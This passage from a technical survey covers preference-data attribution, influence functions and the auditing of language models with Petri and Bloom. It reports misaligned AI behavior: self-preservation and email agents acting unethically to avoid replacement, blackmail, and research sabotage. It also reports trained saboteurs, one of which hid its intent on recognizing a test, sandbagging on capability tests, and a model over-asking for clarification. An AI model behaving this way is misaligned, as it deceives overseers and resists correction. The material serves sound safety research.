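They also found that different models benefit from different pairs. A developer who changes the reference model should therefore recalculate influence, even if the dataset stays the same.

### Attribution during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training examples change from round to round. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) adapts attribution to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the model writes eight responses to each of 64 questions. The researchers multiply the gradient of the PPO loss for each response by an average gradient from reference solutions that people prefer. They discard responses with a negative product and give the others more weight the larger the product is.

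The experiments covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. The method gave a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings. On the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K, 68% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses were correct, compared with 56% with ordinary PPO. Discarding half of the responses at random did worse, so the scores contain useful information. Among responses with a correct final answer, those with negative scores more often contained flawed or nonsensical reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the reference solutions, which ordinary PPO doesn't use.

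The rewards in this experiment came from checking answers, not from human preferences. To trace a model's behavior back to a preference pair, we would need to know how the pair changed the reward model and how the changed rewards affected the language model. Min and colleagues estimate the first effect and Shu and colleagues estimate the second, but neither study connects the two. Attribution is simpler with DPO because it involves only one step.

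### Do the estimates match retraining?

Researchers check influence estimates by training many models on random subsets of the data. They predict each model's loss on a test example by adding up the influences of the training examples, then calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that such tests typically need hundreds or thousands of training runs. Testing the removal of single examples requires especially many repeated runs, because random differences between runs can hide such a small effect. *LoRIF* (2026) averages over 50 random seeds, so removing 50 examples one at a time took 2,550 runs. Most retraining tests therefore use small models.

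Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models:

| Method | How it works | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Influence functions with compressed gradients | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | Influence functions with a layer-by-layer Hessian | 0.26 |
| SOURCE | Approximates the effect of each example over several segments of training | 0.39 |
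| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.98 |

The best method comes from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. They work backwards from the final model through every update to compute exactly how the test loss would respond to a small change in each example's weight. This neither assumes that training has reached a minimum nor approximates the Hessian. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B on instructions, the correlation between predicted and actual test loss was 0.97, while EK-FAC and another gradient method did no better than guessing.

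So training data does have predictable effects on language models, but the approximations that use little compute lose most of the information about them. The exact method takes three to five times as much compute as training for every test output. For the 66 values that Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took from Claude's constitution, with one test output each, that would take as much compute as about 200 to 330 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on the exact method and collects the results for many test outputs in one influence matrix, which is the form a coverage estimate needs. The exact method also fixes the random seed and the data order, so it predicts how one particular run would have changed.

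Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, conclude that influence functions mostly don't work. In one test, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, which was enough to undo the models' safety training. For each harmful output, they then looked for the most influential training example. Three approximations of influence functions picked a harmful example between 0.1% and 21% of the time, while choosing at random would do so 8% of the time. Comparing the models' internal representations of the texts picked one at least 96% of the time.

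Influence functions may perform poorly on large models for three reasons. First, researchers add a small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, a step known as damping. In a large model, this can make the inverse nearly the same as 1/λ times the identity matrix, so the extra computation gives little more than a dot product of gradients. Second, the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning often stops before then. Third, parameter changes may not reflect changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but harmful requests succeeded 91% of the time after harmful fine-tuning and less than 1% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

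The third explanation seems weaker than the other two. Two changes of the same size can point in different directions, and influence functions account for direction through ∇*f*. It's also unclear whether the similarity method finds causes, because harmful examples resemble one another and a method that only matches topics would do well on this test.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this more carefully by teaching a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. Representation similarity did poorly throughout, but influence estimates also got worse when many documents taught the same fact. On one invented task, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but only 45% when there were fifty.

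They traced part of the problem to the factor (1 − *p*) in the gradient, which is close to zero for anything the model predicts confidently, so a fact the model has learned well produces almost no gradient. Changing the loss to remove this factor, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. The preference loss contains the same factor, so a similar change might help with preference pairs, although this experiment didn't use any.

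Other methods that avoid the Hessian haven't reliably solved the problem. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.11 with retraining results on a small language model, even after a wide search for good settings.

Min and colleagues got useful results with DataInf, one of the approximations that failed for Li and colleagues. It may have worked for Min and colleagues because they averaged over at least 50 validation pairs, which reduces noise, and only needed a ranking that was right more often than not. Attributing a single output requires much more precision.

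### Removing the responsible data

Whether removing the identified data removes the behavior may matter more to a developer than correlations do. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 demonstrations. They chose seven behaviors that seemed to appear during this training, including using bold text, refusing harmful requests, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that looked most responsible and trained again. They identified these examples with EK-FAC, with a language model that read every example, or with probes (simple classifiers that run on a model's internal representations). Except for refusal, all three methods generally worked no better than removing random examples.

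EK-FAC also did poorly in a test where the cause of the misbehavior was deliberately added to the training data. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats made the model misbehave in 18.7% of answers to unrelated questions. Removing 6,000 examples lowered the rate to 12.2% when EK-FAC chose them, 13.9% when they were chosen at random, and zero when the language model chose them.

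Weak attribution can't fully explain the main result, since the language model found the planted data but couldn't remove the other behaviors either. Most of the seven behaviors also appeared after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviors before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant style, and that almost any chat data brings them out.

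Attribution has worked better for behaviors with a narrower source. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines an OLMo 2 model that learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the pairs a probe identified and retraining the model reduced this behavior significantly. *Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why probes can do this. It defines influence on a concept instead of on a single output, and finds that simple probes approximate this influence while running more than ten times faster. Quirke and colleagues used exact attribution to find the words that taught a model about biosecurity. Removing the top 10% raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal.

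### From influence to coverage

In most of this work, researchers start with a behavior someone has noticed and search for the data that caused it. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found that certain datasets led Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as fact. To estimate coverage, a developer can instead list behaviors, calculate every preference pair's influence on each one, and flag those that hardly any pair affects.

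Influence functions require a score *f* with a gradient for each behavior. For a refusal, the score can be the log-probability of a good refusal minus that of a harmful answer. For a behavior that no single answer captures, Quirke and colleagues sample several responses, have a language model rate how strongly each shows the behavior, and use these ratings as rewards to calculate a gradient.

It's less obvious how to add up the influences. Take the four entries with made-up numbers from the previous section, and suppose that each behavior has its own weight in a linear reward and that *f* is this weight. We can calculate exact influences after training, or plain dot products at the reference model before training:

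| Behavior | Labels for and against | Exact: sum of sizes | Exact: root of summed squares | Dot product: total push | Dot product: net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a polite apology | 540 and 60 | 2 | 0.14 | 300 | +240 |
| Mention the maximum dose | 10 and 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 6 | +4 |
| Refuse to help with a break-in | 260 and 240 | 2 | 0.09 | 250 | +10 |
| Accept a shutdown | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

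Adding the exact influences with their signs would give zero for every behavior, even when strong influences oppose each other, because the gradients of all the pairs must sum to zero at the minimum of the loss. Ignoring the signs doesn't help much, since the sum is then 2 for any behavior with labels on both sides, however many pairs there are. With fifty times as many pairs, each has about a fiftieth of the influence.

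The square root of the summed squared influences distinguishes 12 pairs from 600. In this example it equals the standard error of the weight, so a high value means a few labels largely determine the behavior. But it is low for well-measured behaviors and zero for the shutdown entry, so a developer who flags low values has to check whether any pair influences the behavior.

The dot products are easier to interpret here. Before DPO training starts, the implicit reward margin is zero for every pair, so each of these pairs pushes its weight up or down by one half. The total push then reflects the number of pairs, and the net push shows whether they agree. For the break-in, the total push is 250 but the net push is only 10. Random labels would typically give a net push of about 11 in either direction, so these labels are no more consistent than random ones. A developer can run this check on real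 data without computing new gradients, since reversing a label before training only changes the gradient's sign.

Calculating influence before training may work about as well as calculating it afterward. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) compared scores from GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The earlier scores predicted the effects of retraining slightly better and were about as good for selecting data. The study used a small model and ordinary text, so the result may not hold for preference training that changes a model a lot.

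We can't use any of these sums to predict what the model would do without the data. Removing all 600 apology pairs would leave the weight at its starting value instead of letting it rise to 2.2, but their influences after training add up to zero, which would predict no change. Removing only the 540 favorable pairs would make the weight strongly negative, because the 60 remaining labels all favor the other response, but the influences predict a fall from 2.2 to only 1.2. Influence functions assume that the effects of single pairs add up, which is reasonable for small changes. Ilyas and Engstrom found that even exact influences became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data instead of 1%. To find out what a large group of pairs holds in place, a developer has to train a model without the group.

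Even if the data has almost no influence on a behavior, the behavior may still be safe, because the reference model may already have it. If the reference model accepts a shutdown in 999 of 1,000 test runs and no pair affects this, the trained model will probably do the same. If the reference model resists in 100 of them, training probably won't have fixed the problem. The influences are near zero in both cases, so the developer has to test the reference model on every flagged behavior.

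## How are the behaviors that training missed found afterwards?

Every estimate made from data alone assumes something about how training generalizes, and that assumption can be wrong. For example, DPO on pairs of refusals lowered one model's refusal rate. Side effects are also hard to anticipate. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to find thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected side effects. Developers therefore have to check the trained model itself.

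A check for missed behaviors has to use situations that did not guide the data collection. Suppose a model fails in 10 of 200 random scenarios, and the developer adds preference pairs for those 10. If the retrained model passes all 200, we know only that the pairs fixed those 10 scenarios. The model might still fail in 5% of other situations, and the developer needs a fresh random sample to find out. Kutasov and colleagues saw a version of this problem when the gains from training on situations like their test did not carry over to broader audits.

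### What each kind of test returns

The simplest check is a fixed set of prompts that the developer keeps out of training. All models answer the same prompts, so the scores are easy to compare. But Anthropic points out that fixed sets go out of date. The prompts can leak into the training data of later models, or models can become so capable that the prompts no longer test what they used to.

Language models can also write the tests. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model writes prompts, a second answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The method found tens of thousands of them without people writing any prompts, but it is not guaranteed to find every serious problem.

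An investigator model searches for prompts that bring out a behavior someone has described. Chowdhury and colleagues trained such investigators with reinforcement learning in 2025, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A successful search proves that the model can behave that way, but not that it often does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cautions that such a search can find behavior too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behavior by looking among the wrong prompts. A method that Anthropic published in March 2026 searches for whole categories of user queries instead of single prompts. That seems more useful for data collection, because a developer can write preference pairs for a category.

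Automated auditing tools hold whole conversations with the model in simulated settings. The best-known open-source ones are Petri, which explores a broad range of behaviors, and Bloom, which measures one behavior in depth.

| Kind of test | What people must supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed held-out evaluation | Prompts and a way to score the answers | A failure rate on those prompts |
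| Model-written tests | A definition of failure | Many prompts on which the model fails |
| Investigator model | A description of one behavior | A prompt that produces the behavior, if the search succeeds |
| Petri | Short descriptions of scenarios | Scored conversations for people to read |
| Bloom | A description of one behavior | How often the behavior appears in scenarios designed to elicit it |

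### Petri and Bloom

With Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes short instructions, called seeds, that describe what to investigate. For each seed, an auditor model talks to the model being tested. The auditor plays the user, simulates any software tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the conversation on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying conversations first.

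The first release tested 14 models with 111 seeds, which Anthropic considered too few to explore many unusual cases. Some models, working as agents for fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing on their own initiative, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A list of behaviors could easily leave this one out. The researchers changed one condition at a time and found that these attempts depended heavily on how much autonomy the instructions gave the model and on whether the company's leaders were complicit.

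Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditor models ran every seed once, which gave 362 conversations per tested model, and three judges scored each conversation. The averages are useful only for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds give a model a chance to misbehave in a particular way, and that number is largely arbitrary. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that even repeated runs of one seed can be hard to compare, because the auditor invents new surroundings each time.

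*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tests for a behavior that a researcher describes, optionally with example conversations. A model interprets the description, writes scenarios, and plays them out with the tested model. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behavior. The rate for self-preservation was 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures don't estimate how often users would see the behavior, since Bloom writes scenarios to provoke it and continues each conversation until it appears or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

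The figures also depend on the models that run the test. People scored 40 conversations by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 judges. The worst judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 0.23. The comparison somewhat favors the Claude models, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying those models' mistakes. The model that conducts the conversation matters too. One test used a model told to become peppier as a conversation went on. With most conducting models, the gap between this model and an ordinary one was about six points, but with GPT-5 it was only one point. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the tester was weak.

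### Testing the auditors

Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by planting behaviors in models and seeing whether auditors find them. In a 2025 auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues recount, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another game, models deliberately did badly on capability tests, and auditors who could see only the models' outputs could not identify those models.

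*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the first game with AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time, partly because agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations and passes the suspicious ones to a person, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

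Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behavior, example conversations and invented documents describing it, and two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, a fairly generous standard.

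| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Petri's conversations and summaries | 30.9% |
| A tool that makes the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| A tool that makes the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

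Most of the improvement came from the helper. Without it, the plain-text tool did no better than ordinary chat, and investigators never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some behaviors. In one set of 16 runs, the investigator noticed a bias against AI regulation 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, compared with once without it. But on average, such tools lowered success on the models that had the more effective training against confessing.

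Petri's conversations helped the investigator find some behaviors and distracted it from others. The investigator recognized a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the conversations, up from 17 without them. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the investigator's successes fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and investigators who read the results spent their time following up on what Petri had flagged.

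How the researchers had planted a behavior affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring behavior would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviors may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves a small, recognizable trace in the model.

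Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds for the audit. A researcher who didn't know which were the saboteurs had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

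The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but there were too few to change the average scores much. If 10 of 2,100 conversations each score nine points higher, the average rises by only 0.04. Developers should read the highest-scoring conversations as well as comparing averages. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

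Planted behaviors can also help estimate how many natural ones remain unfound. If an audit finds 7 of 10 planted behaviors and 14 natural ones, the natural total is about 14/0.7 = 20, so the audit missed about six. This assumes that natural behaviors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for the reason Sheshadri and colleagues give.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate, which we used earlier for the next failure, needs no planted behaviors and also works for the next random probe. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 probes, each a task drawn at random from real use. Among the failures, four kinds appear exactly once and two kinds exactly twice. With *f*₁ the number of kinds seen once and *n* the number of probes, the estimated probability that the next probe shows a new kind of failure is

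$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{4}{1000}=0.4\%.$$

To see why, we can remove each probe in turn and check whether it shows a kind of failure that the other 999 don't. Exactly four of the 1,000 probes do. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain that the formula is therefore exactly right on average for a sample with one probe fewer, so its bias for the full sample is tiny. A single estimate can still be well off. The standard error here is about 0.3 percentage points, so a true probability of 0.8% would not be surprising.

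With a million conversations a day, 0.4% means about 4,000 with a kind of failure that the testers never saw.

The Chao1 formula, which ecologists use to count species, estimates the number of unseen kinds. With *f*₂ the number of kinds seen twice, it is

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{4^2}{2\times 2}=4.$$

The formula assumes that the number of times kind *i* appears in the sample follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ. The expected numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are then the sums of e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the other two. The formula therefore estimates a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds, which is exact only if all kinds are equally common. If there are four unseen kinds, they have an average probability of 0.1% each, but there could instead be hundreds of much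 rarer ones. The estimate is also rough because the counts are so small, and a common correction for small samples gives 2 instead of 4.

Software testers use similar estimates for undiscovered bugs. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) write in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that testers of ordinary software usually want to cover all possible inputs evenly, while testers of AI systems want to cover the situations that arise in use. They also note that other researchers have applied Good–Turing directly to AI evaluation, fixing the number of probes in advance.

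In practice, a developer is more likely to look at the estimate after every batch and stop once it seems low enough. This makes it too optimistic, because testing tends to stop when the estimate happens to be low by chance. Li and colleagues provide an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer looks. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value *u*. Each probe multiplies the gambler's money by

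$$1+\lambda(u-\text{new}),$$

where *new* is 1 if the probe shows a new kind and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the true chance is *u* or more, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the probability of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 5%. If that happens, we can reject *u* with 95% confidence. The true chance falls as testers discover new kinds, so the method also spreads the money over bets that start at different times. Ignoring the cost of doing this, ruling out 0.4% takes about 750 probes in a row without a new kind.

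On recordings of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound with a simple correction for checking the data repeatedly, and even tighter than an uncorrected bound that holds only at one time chosen in advance.

All these estimates describe one fixed model. If a developer adds preference pairs to fix the failures and trains again, the new model may have other failures, and the developer has to start counting again.

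### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer can measure the probability of a behavior that someone can describe, even if it never appears in an ordinary test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

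The automatic judge may have caused some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 responses, 63% of requests would seem to produce harm even if the model were perfectly safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy responds harmfully 20% of the time and the original 0.01%. Of 500 responses from the copy, about 100 are harmful, and their average weight is 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.01%. A sample of 500 from the original would probably contain no harmful responses. In their tests,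 this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also found that rewording a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording reveals little about the others.

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large set will be by testing a much smaller set. They measure the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the behavior and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, fit a straight line, and extend it to predict the scores of rarer prompts.

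Suppose *p* is one in a million for the top 1% of prompts and one in ten thousand for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, so *p* is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

The forecasting method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings for the worst prompt, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

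A second experiment used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and models copying themselves elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller (0.14 versus 0.18) when the bad choice was not yet the more likely one on any test prompt, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Both experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, and real use can involve a far larger increase.

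### When the probes are not random

The estimates all assume that the probes come from the same distribution as real use. Petri's seeds don't, because people write them to provoke misbehavior. Dividing the number of kinds of behavior that appear only once by the 362 conversations would estimate the chance that another conversation in such an audit shows a new kind, but not the chance that a conversation in real use does.

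If the developer knows how the probes differ from real use, they can weight the probes to match. Suppose half of the 1,000 probes are agentic tasks, all four kinds of failure seen exactly once come from those tasks, and only 5% of real use is agentic. Each of these failures then counts a tenth as much, so the estimate falls from 0.4% to 0.04%. If 90% of real use is agentic, it rises to 0.72%. Li and colleagues extend their bound to known differences of this kind. But weighting can't account for situations that the test never includes, and Jones and colleagues warn that users may change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

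Probes also have to be independent. If a developer runs each of 500 scenarios twice, a failure that depends on the scenario will usually appear twice or not at all. Almost no kind of failure will appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate will fall close to zero even if many kinds remain undiscovered. Counting each scenario once avoids this error.

### When the judge miscounts

Someone has to decide which failures are of the same kind. Li and colleagues allow several definitions. A failure can be new because it belongs to an unused category on a fixed list, because existing fixes wouldn't address it, or because it isn't similar enough to earlier failures. The choice can change the results a lot, as can a judge's mistakes:

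| What the judge does | Kinds seen once | Kinds seen twice | Good–Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | 4 | 2 | 0.4% | 4 |
| Merges two of the kinds seen once | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.7 |
| Splits one of the kinds seen twice | 6 | 1 | 0.6% | 18 |
| Adds ten false alarms, each apparently a new kind | 14 | 2 | 1.4% | 49 |

One mistaken merge or split changes the Good–Turing estimate by half or less, but can put the Chao1 estimate anywhere from below 1 to 18. The probability of a new kind of failure therefore seems safer to report than the number of unseen kinds. False alarms distort both estimates badly because they rarely resemble one another. People can reduce this error by checking every failure that appears only once, which here means checking 14 conversations.

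### When the model recognizes the test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, one saboteur model received an unauthorized order to release another model. It wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test, and that refusing could give it more autonomy for sabotage later. It then refused, which would have looked like good behavior to anyone who saw only the answer.

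The size of the error depends on how often the model recognizes tests. If it recognizes 60% of them and never misbehaves in those, a measured failure rate of 0.1% corresponds to a true rate of 0.25%, assuming that recognition is unrelated to how tempting the situation is. The two are probably related, because the scenarios that offer the best opportunity for misconduct also tend to look the most contrived.

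For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to make them more believable and added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to revise. These changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring, but about half of the mentions remained, and models may recognize a test without mentioning it. Some models also took less initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities that were harder to spot in the more realistic scenarios.

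Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the tested model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* documentation explains that the auditor then has less to invent, so the model has fewer oddities to notice. The auditor still plays the user, though, and a model may find this unconvincing.

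## What does a model do where its training data is silent?

Audits can find behaviors that training missed, but they don't explain where those behaviors come from. Suppose a preference dataset teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests in chat, and the developer then gives the model software tools. If no pair in the data involves a tool, the labels don't determine what the model will do with one.

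The model might keep its pretraining prior, meaning its tendencies before any alignment training. It might extend the trained behavior and refuse to use the tools for anything dangerous. Or it might extend another pattern that fits the same preference pairs. For example, if every preferred response begins with an apology, the model could apologize and then carry out the request. Experiments have produced examples of all three outcomes.

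### The pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 fell back on its prior in the blackmail tests because its alignment data consisted mostly of chat without tools. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would act.

One test gave some support for this. Given a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Its safety training seems to have applied partly to a character called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under that name.

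The researchers also tried to change the prior itself. They trained a base model (one with only pretraining) on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, and then on general chat transcripts. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios, but the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained without them. A much larger set of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both rates are for models with only light chat training, so they aren't comparable with the rates for finished Claude models.

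*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the prior more directly by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave more, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

So training on text about AI affects how a model acts where alignment data is thin. It's less clear that the model reverts to its prior. The stories show an AI making good decisions and often include its reasons, so they may work as alignment data in an unusual format. To show that the model reverts, researchers would have to compare it with its own base model in the same situations, which is difficult because base models don't reliably act as assistants.

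### Data close to the test and far from it

Filling a gap with data that resembles the failures can have a limited effect. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in their tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option. Average misconduct in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, which the researchers attribute to how poorly that model scores such situations.

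They got better results by changing how the assistant explained itself. Before generating responses, they added instructions to the system prompt (the text that sets up the assistant's role), such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. They then removed those instructions and trained on the remaining text. The assistant still declined the unethical option, but it reasoned more about its values, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

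The dataset of advice to users about ethical dilemmas worked best for its size. In one example, a user who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
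|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, unethical option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning shown | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Both versions of the dataset covered the same kinds of situations, so counting situations would not have distinguished the version that nearly solved the problem from the one that hardly helped.

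The advice dataset also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, ahead of both the smaller and the larger test-like sets. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The released models differ in other ways, so the experiment comparing datasets is better evidence.

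### One dataset, several possible lessons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of data that fits more than one value. Its chat transcripts express preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might hold these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because they like those cheeses.

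In one experiment, two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model first trained on different documents about how the model should behave. One set of documents explained the model's cheese preferences by affordability, the other by attachment to America. Both copies then trained on the same transcripts about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the transcripts had some effect. But because both copies trained on the same transcripts, analyzing the transcripts alone could not have predicted which value each copy would learn.

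The method also worked on a more serious problem, AI agents that act unethically to protect themselves or their goals. Li and colleagues wrote guidance on why an AI shouldn't do this, trained two Qwen models on documents about the guidance, and then fine-tuned them on simple chat conversations. They tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With enough such conversations, the second model did nearly as well without the documents, so their benefit may partly be that they reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

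Explaining rules also changed how the models applied them. With documents that only stated the rules, one model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules reduced the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%.

A dataset can also lead a model to learn an unwanted rule that isn't noticeable in any single example. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every training example was reasonable, but all of them included a question to the user, and the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". The data had no contrast between clear and unclear requests, so "always ask" fit it as well as the intended rule.

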